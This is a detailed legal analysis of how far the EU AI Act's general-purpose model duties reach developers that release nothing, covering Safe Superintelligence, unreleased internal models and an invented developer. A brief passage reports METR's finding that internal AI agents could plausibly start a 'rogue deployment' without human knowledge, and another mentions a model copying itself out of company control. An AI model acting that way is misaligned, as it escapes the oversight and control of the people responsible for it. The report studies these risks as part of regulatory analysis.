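# How far the EU AI Act reaches developers that place no model on the European market

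## The AI Act, the most capable models and developers that release nothing

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and has applied in stages. It bans certain uses of AI and regulates AI in sensitive settings such as hiring. Chapter V covers companies that provide the large models behind products like ChatGPT. They must document their models, publish a summary of the training content and, for the most capable models, assess and reduce the risks. Most of these duties apply only if the company places its model on the European market. A company can train one of the most capable models in the world without doing so, and what the Act then requires of it is partly an open question.

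### A law on the pattern of product safety

The market condition comes from European product-safety law. The EU has long regulated toys, lifts and machinery in the same general way. Before a manufacturer first sells a product in the Union, it must make sure the product meets the legal requirements and keep the paperwork to prove it. National authorities monitor products on the market and can order dangerous ones withdrawn, but they mostly have no role before a product reaches the market.

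The AI Act follows this pattern and borrows much of its vocabulary. Recital 9 ties the rules for high-risk AI to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's 2008 package of common rules for products. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles. They help to interpret the articles but cannot override them.) The most important phrase the Act borrows is "placing on the market", which means supplying a model or system to the Union market for the first time as part of a commercial activity, even if the supplier charges nothing.

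Some product laws also cover a machine that a manufacturer builds and runs in its own factory. The AI Act has a similar concept, "putting into service", which means supplying an AI system for first use to a deployer (a person or body that uses the system under its own authority) or for the provider's own use in the Union.

The market condition suits lifts better than large AI models. A lift in the manufacturer's warehouse has no passengers to injure, but a company can use a model extensively without releasing it, and thieves can copy the model from the company's servers. The condition is partly inherited from the regulation of products such as toys, but it also gives a European regulator a reason to concern itself with a company in California. A law without the condition would need some other reason.

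### Models, systems and providers

The Act treats models and systems differently, which matters for a company that releases nothing. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, text or decisions. In practice, this usually means a model plus an interface and other components. ChatGPT is a system, and the trained network inside it is a model. "Putting into service" applies to systems, and Article 2(1)(a), the main clause on the Act's scope, does not use the phrase for models.

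Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. Because this wording is broad, the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers gives a rule of thumb, under which a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (elementary calculations such as multiplications) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The definition may still exclude a narrow model above that threshold or include a versatile one below it.

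The AI Act's duties for models fall on providers. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market, or puts the system into service, under its own name. This applies wherever the provider is based, but market placement is part of the definition. In ordinary English, a company that trains a model and keeps it private is the model's developer, and calling it a provider would be a stretch.

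### The systemic-risk threshold

The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models"). The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists two ways a model can enter this class. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once the total computation used to train it passes 10^25 floating-point operations. The second is for the Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission must adjust the thresholds when technical progress requires it, but the figure was still 10^25 after the amendments of July 2026.

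A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks once its model meets the threshold, or once it becomes known that the model will. The two weeks can therefore start during training, at least for a company that counts as a provider. In the notification, the provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model is less capable than its computation suggests, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties no longer apply; otherwise they apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

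Article 51 classifies models by their capabilities, with no condition about sale or release. The amount of computation used to train a model is the same however many people use it. (The definition of a general-purpose AI model does have an exception for research and prototyping before market placement, but its scope is disputed.) The Act's duties, however, depend on what a company does with its model. A non-releasing developer, meaning a company that trains a systemic-risk model and supplies it to nobody outside, can therefore have a model that meets the Article 51 criteria without doing what triggers the duties.

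### The AI Office and the timetable

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises general-purpose AI models. Its powers legally belong to the Commission and include demanding documents, testing models and ordering a provider to take measures.

The Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on who has to comply with the model duties. Providers can follow a separate, voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page gives three of the four dates below; the July 2026 entry is for the amending law.

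- 2 August 2025: the duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply.
- July 2026: the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, came into force.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these providers, including fines.
- 2 August 2027: providers must have brought into line any model that they placed on the market before 2 August 2025.

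The Act's timetable also depends on market placement. Models already on the market in August 2025 get two extra years to comply, and the schedule does not cover models that never reach the market.

### Safe Superintelligence

The closest real example of a developer that releases nothing is Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. On its website, SSI describes a plan with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than people, and says it will sell nothing before then. The company presents this as a safety measure because it frees staff from product cycles and short-term commercial pressure. Its offices are in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, both outside the EU.

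Investors have put billions of dollars into this plan. Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025) page records a first round of $1 billion in September 2024. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch, adds $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, and $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. That makes about $8 billion for a company of roughly 50 people. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), in the Israeli business paper Globes, puts the total at $7 billion. Nvidia and SSI disclosed no terms, and the $5 billion figure comes from a person briefed on the deal, cited in Seetharaman's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that SSI had no revenue.

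The money is going into computation. Nvidia and SSI said in their joint announcement (Nvidia, 2026) that the deal would raise SSI's computing capacity by an order of magnitude, and Sutskever said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that SSI expects to reach that capacity within 12 months.

SSI had still released nothing by 14 November 2026. FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) lists no model, product, paper, public demonstration or API (an interface through which outside software can use a model) in the company's 29 months. In August an investor, Gavin Baker, said a first model was about to launch, but none did. In a longer-range forecast, FutureSearch gives a 42% chance that SSI will have shown the public nothing by the end of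 2028. That is one forecaster's judgement about a very secretive company, and Sutskever has said that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve gradual release.

SSI is an imperfect test case for the AI Act because it has not published how much computation any of its models took to train, so outsiders can't tell whether it has passed 10^25 operations. With $8 billion and ten times the hardware on the way, it could plausibly pass that mark without telling anyone.

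### Unreleased models at large companies

Companies that sell models also hold some back, usually temporarily but possibly permanently. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, uses "internal deployment" to mean that a developer makes a model or system available only inside its organisation; "internal use" means the same thing here. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Anthropic deployed snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 to its staff during late-stage training. Pistillo worries most about developers using their best models to design and train successors, which they can do without customers.

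The best outside look at these models so far comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made one highly robust. It expected that limit to change within months. These findings apply whether or not a company has released the model. In a later progress report to its supporters, METR (2026) argued that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for such risks than the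 usual assessment of one model at its public release.

None of the four companies' internal models was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May 2026, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary of METR's full report. The assessment closed on 16 March, which suggests that any significant lead the companies had then was gone about two months later. This is a rough inference from two dates, and it probably overstates how far publicly available models had caught up, because a company can publish documentation for a model that it doesn't offer for general sale. The assessment was also voluntary. Any of the companies could have withdrawn silently, and each could redact what it liked, though METR says that it flagged redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

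A two-month lag before release would mostly just delay the Act's duties, which would apply once the model reached the market. By the autumn, though, some people inside the companies doubted that release would come at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November, from more than two dozen sources, that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, describes the Axios story as saying that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models. Neither company has announced such a decision. These are the views of unnamed employees, and both companies have strong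 commercial reasons to release what they train. But people at two leading developers now take seriously the option of keeping the best model internal, and some of them favour it on safety grounds.

Anthropic and OpenAI would be in a different position from SSI if they kept a model unreleased. Both sell other models in Europe, so they already have duties as providers, and the dispute would be about whether those duties also cover the unreleased model. They also have a working relationship with the AI Office, which a company that has never sold anything does not have.

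### An invented example

From here on, this report uses an invented developer as its example, because the rules are easier to test when all the facts are known. The developer is a US company with no revenue. It has trained one general-purpose AI model using 3 × 10^26 floating-point operations, 30 times the systemic-risk threshold, and has released nothing in Europe or anywhere else.

A standard approximation for the number of floating-point operations needed to train a model is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). Training a model with one trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 operations.

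The example does not describe SSI, whose training computation is unknown. The company in the example starts with no European customers, staff, partners or servers, so that each can be added separately. Its model's training computation alone would trigger the Act's presumption of high-impact capabilities, but it is much less clear whether the company is a provider.

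## What "placing on the market" means and which duties wait for it

Whether the invented developer has any duties for its model depends on four provisions of the AI Act that refer to one another. AGORA's *EU AI Act*, a copy of the original law in a public database of AI legislation, gives their wording.

- Article 2(1)(a) sets the Act's scope. For models, it covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", wherever the providers are based.
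- Article 3(3) defines a provider, and a company meets the definition for a model only if it places that model on the market.
- Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the "first making available" of a model on the Union market.
- Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying a model to the Union market as part of a commercial activity.

The Act's scope and its definition of a provider both refer to placing a model on the market, so a company that has supplied its model to nobody seems to fall outside them. The definition also applies to each model separately, so selling one model in Europe makes a company the provider of that model but doesn't by itself make it the provider of another model that it keeps to itself.

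### Supply, the Union market and commercial activity

The Act does not define "supply", "Union market" or "commercial activity". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell readers to interpret "placing on the market" in line with the Commission's older handbook on product law, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022). The Blue Guide is not binding, but national market authorities rely on it heavily, according to *The New Blue* (2022), the law firm Cooley's summary of the latest edition.

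Supply normally means that a product passes from one party to another, and the product has to exist first. EDANA's *The Implementation of the General Product Safety Regulation* (2026), a trade association's guidance that reproduces the relevant passages, gives the example of a contract to manufacture something to agreed specifications and deliver it later. Signing that contract does not place the product on the market. By analogy, a developer that signs a customer for a model still in training has probably not placed the model yet. A product that a company makes for its own use is also off the market, unless the particular law covers own use. (Lawyers disagree about whether this holds for AI models that a company uses internally. Cooley also points out that one example in the 2022 edition seems to treat supply to a manufacturer's own employees as placement.)

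Whether a product is supplied on the "Union market" depends mainly on where its users are. Pistillo quotes the Blue Guide's rule that supply counts only when the product is "intended for end use on the Union market". The law firm Noerr explains that the guide defines an end user as a person or company resident or established in the Union. Professional users count as well as consumers. For online sales, the test is whether the seller targets users in the Union, and physical delivery to one of them is enough to meet that test. For a model, the nearest equivalent to physical delivery is probably a working account or a completed download. If a company blocks European accounts and someone in Lyon gets around the block, it would be hard to say that the company was targeting Europe.

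None of these tests depends on where the developer is. A laboratory in Paris that trains a model and supplies it to nobody has not placed it on the market, any more than a laboratory in California has. The Paris laboratory could even sell the model to American customers, for use in America, without meeting the test, whereas the Californian one would meet it by selling to a single bank in Lyon. (Location matters more for AI systems, because Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers established or located in the Union.)

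"Commercial activity" is also broad. Pistillo quotes the Blue Guide, which describes it as providing goods "in a business related context". Even a non-profit can engage in it, depending on how regularly it supplies the product, what the product is and what the supplier intends. Lack of revenue would therefore not by itself exempt a company like Safe Superintelligence if it gave a model away to European users as part of building its business.

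The European Commission lists ordinary examples of placement in its guidelines. A developer places a model on the market when, for the first time, it makes the model available in the Union in any of these ways:

- through a software library or an API;
- as a download from a public repository;
- as a physical copy;
- through a cloud computing service;
- by copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure;
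- inside a chatbot on the web or a mobile app.

Placement doesn't require a public launch. A confidential installation for one European customer counts, and so does a free upload. The Commission also includes certain kinds of internal use, where nobody outside the developer receives the model. Most of the dispute about developers that don't release their models concerns this last example.

### What providers must do, and when

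Recital 97, which Pistillo quotes, gives the default rule that the duties for model providers apply "once" the models are on the market. The table lists the main duties from Articles 52 to 55. The timing in the right-hand column combines the Act's text with the Commission's guidelines and assumes that the company eventually places its model on the Union market.

| Duty | Article | When it starts |
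|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model | 52(1) | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will meet it |
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | 53(1)(a) | At placement, with updates afterwards |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | 53(1)(b) | At placement, with updates afterwards |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53(1)(c) | From the start of the main training run |
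| Publish a summary of the training content | 53(1)(d) | At placement |
| Appoint a representative in the Union, if based outside it | 54(1) | Before placement |
| Evaluate a systemic-risk model, and assess and reduce its risks | 55(1)(a) and (b) | From the start of the main training run |
| Report serious incidents to the AI Office | 55(1)(c) | Without undue delay |
| Protect the model and its hardware from attack | 55(1)(d) | From the start of the main training run, where appropriate |

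The copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect rights holders' objections to the use of their work, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Developers gather most of their data before training starts, so a policy that began only with the training run would come after most of that work was done. Under the Commission's guidelines, reportable incidents include serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself out of the company's control, which could happen even if nobody outside the company had ever used the model.

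Several of these duties start before placement, so they may also apply to a company that never intends to place its model. The duty to appoint an authorised representative fairly clearly does not apply to such a company. Article 54, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint one "prior to placing" its model on the Union market, and a company that never places a model never reaches that deadline. But the wording shows that the Act sometimes uses "provider" for a company that has not yet placed a model, which matters for notification.

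### Must a developer with no plan to release notify the Commission?

The duty to notify can arise before training begins. Developers allocate hardware well before a large training run, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total computation in advance. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the two-week notification period starts when the estimate is made. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits (3.0 × 10^26 for the invented developer) and explain how the company arrived at it. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

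Article 52(1) puts this duty on "the relevant provider", but a company training its first model has placed nothing on the market, so it isn't yet a provider under Article 3(3). If Article 52 used the word in that strict sense, a first-time developer could never owe a notification during training, and the early deadline would be pointless for such companies. "Provider" must therefore cover at least companies that plan to place their model on the Union market. The disagreement is over whether it also covers any company that trains a large enough model.

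The best argument for including every developer is that Article 52(1), like Article 51, depends on computation and has no separate market condition. The European Commission supports this reading in its FAQ, where it writes that providers must notify it "when developing a model with systemic risk". As a matter of policy, a regulator that wants to know about dangerous models would presumably also want to know about secret ones, and before training ends.

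On the other side, Article 2(1)(a) applies to the whole Act, and it covers only providers that place models on the market in the Union. If Article 52 had no such limit, a company in Japan with no European customers, staff or plans would have to report its training run to the European Commission. Lawmakers can impose duties that broad, but one would expect them to do so explicitly. Under Recital 112, in the copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, notification also helps the AI Office "to anticipate the placing on the market" of systemic-risk models. That purpose does not apply if a company is not going to place its model on the market.

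The Commission's wording mostly supports this limit too. When the duties began in August 2025, the Commission expected notifications from providers that had trained, were training or were planning to train a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market". Its FAQ that mentions "developing" a model also refers to notifying the AI Office about models "to be placed on the EU market". The disputed exception in Article 3(63) for research and prototyping before placement is another obstacle to reading the duties more broadly.

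The reading limited to planned European releases therefore looks stronger, because it gives the early deadline effect and stretches the definition of a provider no further than necessary. But it is not certain, since no court has settled the point. Christoph Winter, who edits a scholarly commentary on these provisions, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

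This reading also makes the duty depend on a company's intentions, which can be vague. Safe Superintelligence's plan to sell nothing before superintelligence could mean that it is training today's models purely for research, or with a view to an eventual worldwide product. Article 52 doesn't specify how firm the plan or how soon the launch must be for the duty to apply. A company that hasn't decided has a decent argument that the duty doesn't apply yet, but that argument would be weaker if the company had shown investors a launch schedule that included Germany.

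### Could the Commission designate the model anyway?

The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risks without waiting for a notification. Its *Article 52* page, which shows no changes to this article from the 2026 amendments, lists two powers to do so. Under Article 52(1), the Commission may designate a model if it becomes aware of it and nobody has notified the Commission. Article 52(4) gives it a general power to designate models using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The sentences granting these powers don't require anyone to have placed the model on the market.

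The European Commission's guidelines describe the Article 52(1) power as a response to a provider that broke its duty to notify. If a developer that doesn't release its model has no such duty, there is no breach to respond to. Article 52(4) doesn't depend on a breach, so it's the more promising route. Most of the Annex XIII criteria concern the model itself, such as its size, training data, computation and test results, while others concern its reach, such as the number of business users in the Union. The invented developer's model would presumably rank high on computation but have no users.

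A bigger obstacle is the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must have a significant effect on the Union market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to areas such as public health and security. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning the chain of companies that build on a model and use it, which an unreleased model doesn't have. The Commission could reply that a stolen model could quickly gain such a chain, and that the harm only has to be foreseeable. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on a theft or an accident to create the link to Europe that the developer has avoided.

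Even a valid designation might achieve little, because the resulting duties fall on the model's provider, and designating a model doesn't place it on the market or make its developer a provider. The Commission would have to learn that the model existed before it could designate it. It would then add the model to its published list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, and the listing might embarrass a secretive company.

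### Duties that reach back into training

Article 55 creates a similar puzzle, because it requires a provider to manage systemic risks over the model's whole lifecycle. The European Commission starts the lifecycle at the large pre-training run, in which a model acquires its general abilities. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice commit to the same duty in more detail. In the text Pistillo quotes, they promise to manage risks during development, before placing the model on the market, and to continue developing it only if they judge the risks acceptable.

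Pistillo warns that a duty to manage risks before release, for a model that the Act covers, doesn't show that the Act covers a model that is never released. The Commission's guidelines offer a slight textual argument for covering such a model, because they require documentation for each model "placed on the market" but risk assessment for "each model throughout its entire lifecycle". This difference in wording is probably not enough to support a duty by itself, since Article 55 is still addressed to providers and Article 2(1)(a) still sets the Act's scope.

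The lifecycle rule matters much more for companies that release part of what they develop. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run, before or after release, as work on the same model. Suppose Anthropic or OpenAI sells one version of a model in Europe and keeps a stronger version, from the same pre-training run, for its staff. On the Commission's view, these are one model, and the risk duties cover both. If the stronger version comes from a new pre-training run, it is a separate model, and the company can argue that it has never placed that model on the market. If the invented developer released a weakened version of its model in Europe, the risk duties would, by the Commission's reasoning, also cover the full version.

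Distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another, is harder to classify. The Commission mentions it among the techniques that make it unclear where one model ends and another begins, but doesn't say whether releasing a small distilled model would bring the large original into scope. That could matter a lot, because a company might prefer to keep its largest model internal and sell cheaper models distilled from it.

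### A timeline for the invented developer

Suppose the invented developer settled its training plan on 2 March 2026 and estimated that the run would take 3.0 × 10^26 operations. The run began on 1 April and lasted 120 days at a constant rate, so it used 2.5 × 10^24 operations a day and reached 10^25 after four days. The middle column assumes the developer always planned a European launch on 1 February 2027. The right-hand column assumes it never planned to release the model, and that only developers planning a European release have to notify.

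| Date | European launch planned | No release planned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2026: the company estimates 3.0 × 10^26 operations | The two weeks for notification start | No duty |
| 16 March 2026 | Last day to notify the Commission | No duty |
| 1 April 2026: pre-training starts | Risk management, security and copyright duties start | No duty |
| 5 April 2026: training reaches 10^25 operations | Above this figure, the presumption of high-impact capabilities applies | The model passes the threshold, but no duty follows |
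| 30 July 2026: pre-training ends | Risk management continues | No duty |
| 2 August 2026: the Commission's enforcement powers begin | A missing notification can now lead to a fine | Nothing to enforce |
| By 31 January 2027 | The company appoints a representative in the Union and finishes its documents | No duty |
| 1 February 2027: planned launch | All provider duties apply | No duty |

If every developer had to notify, the company with no release plans would also have to do so by 16 March 2026. Even then, it might not have to manage risks under Article 55, because the duty to notify could apply without the other duties.

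The duties are harder to apply to a company that changes its mind. Suppose the developer decides on 11 January 2027 to launch in Europe after all. The model passed the threshold nine months earlier, so the two-week deadline counted from that date has long passed. Counting from the decision would be sensible and would give a deadline of 25 January, but Article 52 doesn't provide for this. The company also can't assess risks during a training run that has already ended, so presumably it would have to catch up before the launch. The European Commission doesn't require providers of models already on the market in August 2025 to retrain them to correct past actions that can't be undone, but it hasn't said the same for a company that decides late.

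### Selling elsewhere and keeping the model out of Europe

Some developers release a model but exclude Europe. Selling a model to American customers for use in America doesn't place it on the Union market, so this can be a lawful way to avoid the model duties. But it's riskier than releasing nothing, because customers can bring the model into Europe themselves.

Meta is the best-known example. It publishes the parameters of its Llama models for download under its own licence. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would hold back its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, because regulation in Europe was unpredictable. Its immediate concern was data protection law, more than the AI Act. For the multimodal models in Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, and for Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta's terms gave no licence to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies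 with their principal place of business there. But the terms made an exception for end users of products that contain the models, so a European could use an American company's app with Llama 4 inside it.

That exception matters under a rule that the European Commission introduced in its July 2025 guidelines. If a developer supplies its model to another company outside the Union, and that company builds it into an AI system and brings the system to Europe, the Commission treats the model as placed on the Union market too. The developer is the model's provider unless it has excluded distribution and use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the model's integration into systems meant for Europe. If it has, the company that built the system becomes the model's provider.

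So if the invented company licensed its model to a software firm in Texas under a contract that didn't mention Europe, the firm's first sale in Germany could make the company a provider with all the systemic-risk duties. Meta's clause, which predates the guidelines, would probably also fail the test, because it withheld rights from Europeans who wanted to build with the models but allowed products containing the models to reach European users. A safer clause would forbid customers from offering in the Union any product built on the model. The Commission doesn't say whether the developer must also enforce such a clause or block downloads from European addresses, but a licence term that everyone ignores might eventually stop counting as a clear exclusion.

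The legal basis for shifting the duties onto the downstream company is weak. Under Article 3(3), a provider develops a model or has someone develop it, but the firm in Texas only bought access to a finished product. The Commission's stated aim is that all general-purpose models used in the Union should comply with the Act, and without the rule a contract clause could leave a model in use across Europe with no provider. That gives lawmakers a good reason to want such a rule, but a court might decide that the Act doesn't contain it.

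The firm would also find this role hard to fill, because it would have to document a training process it never saw and assess systemic risks in a model it may be unable to inspect. Careful companies would therefore probably refuse to build European products on an excluded model unless the developer agreed to help with compliance.

A company can also become a provider by modifying someone else's model heavily enough. The European Commission usually sets the threshold at one third of the original training computation. For the invented developer's model, that threshold would be 10^26 operations. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model drops to one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. By keeping its training computation secret, the developer could therefore lower the threshold for its customers by a factor of 30.

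## When a developer's internal use counts as placing a model on the market

The European Commission's list of ways to place a model on the market ends with certain kinds of internal use. This entry matters most for the hypothetical developer, because nobody outside the company uses its model. It comes from recital 97 of the AI Act, and lawyers disagree about what the recital means and how much legal effect a recital can have.

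For simplicity, suppose that the developer's staff use the model inside the Union and that none of the Act's research exemptions applies.

### Recital 97, sentence by sentence

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act has 15 sentences, as numbered in an unofficial online copy (*Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*). The early sentences distinguish models from systems, and the dispute about internal use concerns the last six.

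- Sentence 10: The duties of model providers apply once their models are on the market.
- Sentence 11: When a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The model duties then "continue to apply" alongside the duties for systems.
- Sentence 12: The model duties "in any case" do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights.
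- Sentence 13: Because of the harm they could do, systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
- Sentences 14 and 15: The definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before placing them on the market. The duties apply if the company later places such a model.

Sentence 11 creates a legal fiction. A company could count as having placed a model on the market without supplying it to anyone, because putting a system into service includes using it oneself. On its own, the sentence would cover almost every internal use of a model by its developer.

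The sentence is not entirely clear, though. If the duties for models "continue" to apply, they presumably applied already, as they would for a company that sells a model through an API, also builds it into a chatbot, and then argues that only the rules for systems matter for the chatbot. But a model already on the market doesn't need to be treated as if it were. The sentence must therefore also cover some models that would not otherwise count as on the market, and the obvious candidates are those that reach the public only inside the developer's own products. It is less obvious that the sentence also covers models inside tools that only the developer's staff use.

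The exclusion in sentence 12 is some of the best evidence that internal use can count as placing a model on the market. If internal use never triggered the duties, lawmakers would have had no reason to exclude the harmless kinds. But lawmakers sometimes add a sentence just to reassure people, and the words "in any case" sound like reassurance.

Sentence 13 makes most sense as an exception to sentence 12. It comes straight after the exclusion and gives a reason for treating the most capable models more strictly than others. On this view, a systemic-risk model never benefits from the exclusion, but it must still count as placed on the market under another provision, such as sentence 11. A literal reading of "always" would apply the duties to every systemic-risk model, whether or not anyone has placed it on the market, which would contradict sentence 10 and Article 2(1)(a). A much weaker reading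 is that systemic-risk models get no special leniency once they are on the market.

### The internal-process example in the Commission's guidelines

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) gives nine examples of placing a model on the market. The ninth is using a model in an internal process that is essential to a product or service offered to third parties or that affects people's rights in the Union.

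The Commission seems to have inverted the exclusion in sentence 12. Under the recital, the duties do not apply if the process is inessential and affects nobody's rights. Under the guidelines, the company has placed the model on the market if the process is essential or affects someone's rights. The guidelines' version doesn't strictly follow from the recital's, because excluding some internal uses from the duties does not make every other internal use a placement. Another rule has to do that. It could be sentence 11 or the definition of placement in Article 3(9), but the Commission does not explain which one it relies on.

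The internal-use example also seems to differ from the other eight, in each of which a company makes something available or uploads it for the first time on the Union market. The internal example has no recipient and no first supply. The Commission tells readers to assess every example case by case, in line with the Act's definitions and the Blue Guide. But the Blue Guide generally doesn't treat products for a company's own use as placed on the market, so following this advice weakens the case for the Commission's own example.

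Elsewhere in the guidelines, the European Commission repeats sentence 11's rule about a provider's own systems but leaves out the exclusion in sentence 12. Taken literally, this means that a company places its model on the market whenever it puts into service any internal tool built on the model. The internal-process example would then add very little, since nearly every internal process uses some tool. The two passages fit together better if the exclusion for harmless internal uses still limits the rule on own systems.

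The Commission doesn't define "essential". Pistillo mentions AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models and used to make Google's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient. Gemini is already on the market, but a company could build the same kind of agent on an unreleased model. Google could presumably run its services without these efficiency gains, so this use looks helpful but not essential. Using an unreleased model to screen every message to a public chatbot for attacks would more plausibly count as essential.

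The condition about people's rights could be very broad. A tool that ranks job applicants clearly affects their rights, but a tool that summarises staff emails also processes personal data. If processing personal data were enough to affect people's rights, the exclusion would cover hardly any office use.

Law firms have mostly accepted the Commission's example. Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025) says the Act generally doesn't apply to a model that a company uses only internally, subject to both of the Commission's conditions. In one of its examples, staff at a financial technology company use a model to produce investment recommendations. The clients never use the model themselves, but it is essential to the service and influences what happens to them, so the company is a provider. Weil doesn't classify a company as a provider when its employees use a model to draft internal reports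 and summarise work. This second example suggests Weil doesn't think every use of employees' data affects their rights.

Weil doesn't discuss sentence 13 and its examples are ordinary businesses, so its answer of "Generally, no" gives little assurance to a company with a systemic-risk model. The law firm Freshfields also lists internal processes among the Commission's examples. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* describes the guidelines as non-binding but "a de facto standard for compliance". A company that follows such advice will probably comply with the Commission's example even if the example's legal basis is weak.

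### The Commission's earlier answer on systemic-risk models

Before it published the guidelines, the Commission took a stricter position on the most capable models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* is a set of questions and answers from the period when experts were still drafting the Code of Practice. It combines sentences 11, 12 and 13 into one rule. A provider places its model on the market if it builds the model into its own system and then markets that system or puts it into service, unless all of these conditions hold:

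- the provider uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties;
- the use does not affect people's rights;
- the model is not a systemic-risk model.

A systemic-risk model cannot meet the last condition, so its developer cannot use the exclusion. If a company builds such a model into a coding assistant for 20 employees in the Union, it has placed the model on the market under this rule, even if the assistant is unrelated to any product and affects nobody's rights.

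The company could try to rebut the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities, but arguing that it keeps the model internal would probably fail. In its guidelines, the European Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason for declassifying a model, because it considers that the model still poses the risks the measures are meant to control. Keeping a model internal may well count as a safety measure.

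Even this strict rule wouldn't cover a finished systemic-risk model that nobody uses, because the rule applies only when the company builds the model into a system and puts that system into service.

It's unclear whether the Commission still holds this position. Its list of examples in the guidelines and the later FAQ repeat only the conditions about third parties and people's rights, and neither mentions an exception for systemic-risk models. The Commission may have changed its mind, but leaving the exception out of a list of examples doesn't amount to rejecting it. Since the Commission has promised to base its enforcement on the guidelines, a company could fairly complain if it were fined on the basis of an older answer that the guidelines didn't repeat. The Commission could still return to the stricter position in new guidelines, because sentence 13 is still in the recital.

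### Pistillo's argument from integration

Pistillo reaches nearly the same result without relying on the questions and answers. His argument has five steps:

1. When frontier companies use AI internally, they usually use general-purpose models, and often their most capable ones.
2. To get much use out of a model, the company has to build it into a system with an interface, tools and permissions.
3. The company puts that system into service when it makes the system available for its own use in the Union. Article 3(11) covers "own use", and a system's intended purpose is whatever its provider intends, which can be internal work.
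4. Under recital 97, the model inside the system then counts as placed on the market.
5. Article 2(1)(a) therefore applies to the model, and so do the duties for providers.

The factual steps are strong. A model that automates AI research, for example, needs access to computing power and the company's code, and a way to use both. In an FAQ on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), the European Commission says that an agent will typically count as an AI system because it will usually have an interface. Pistillo accepts that a bare model outside any system would not count, but few companies would find a model much use in that form.

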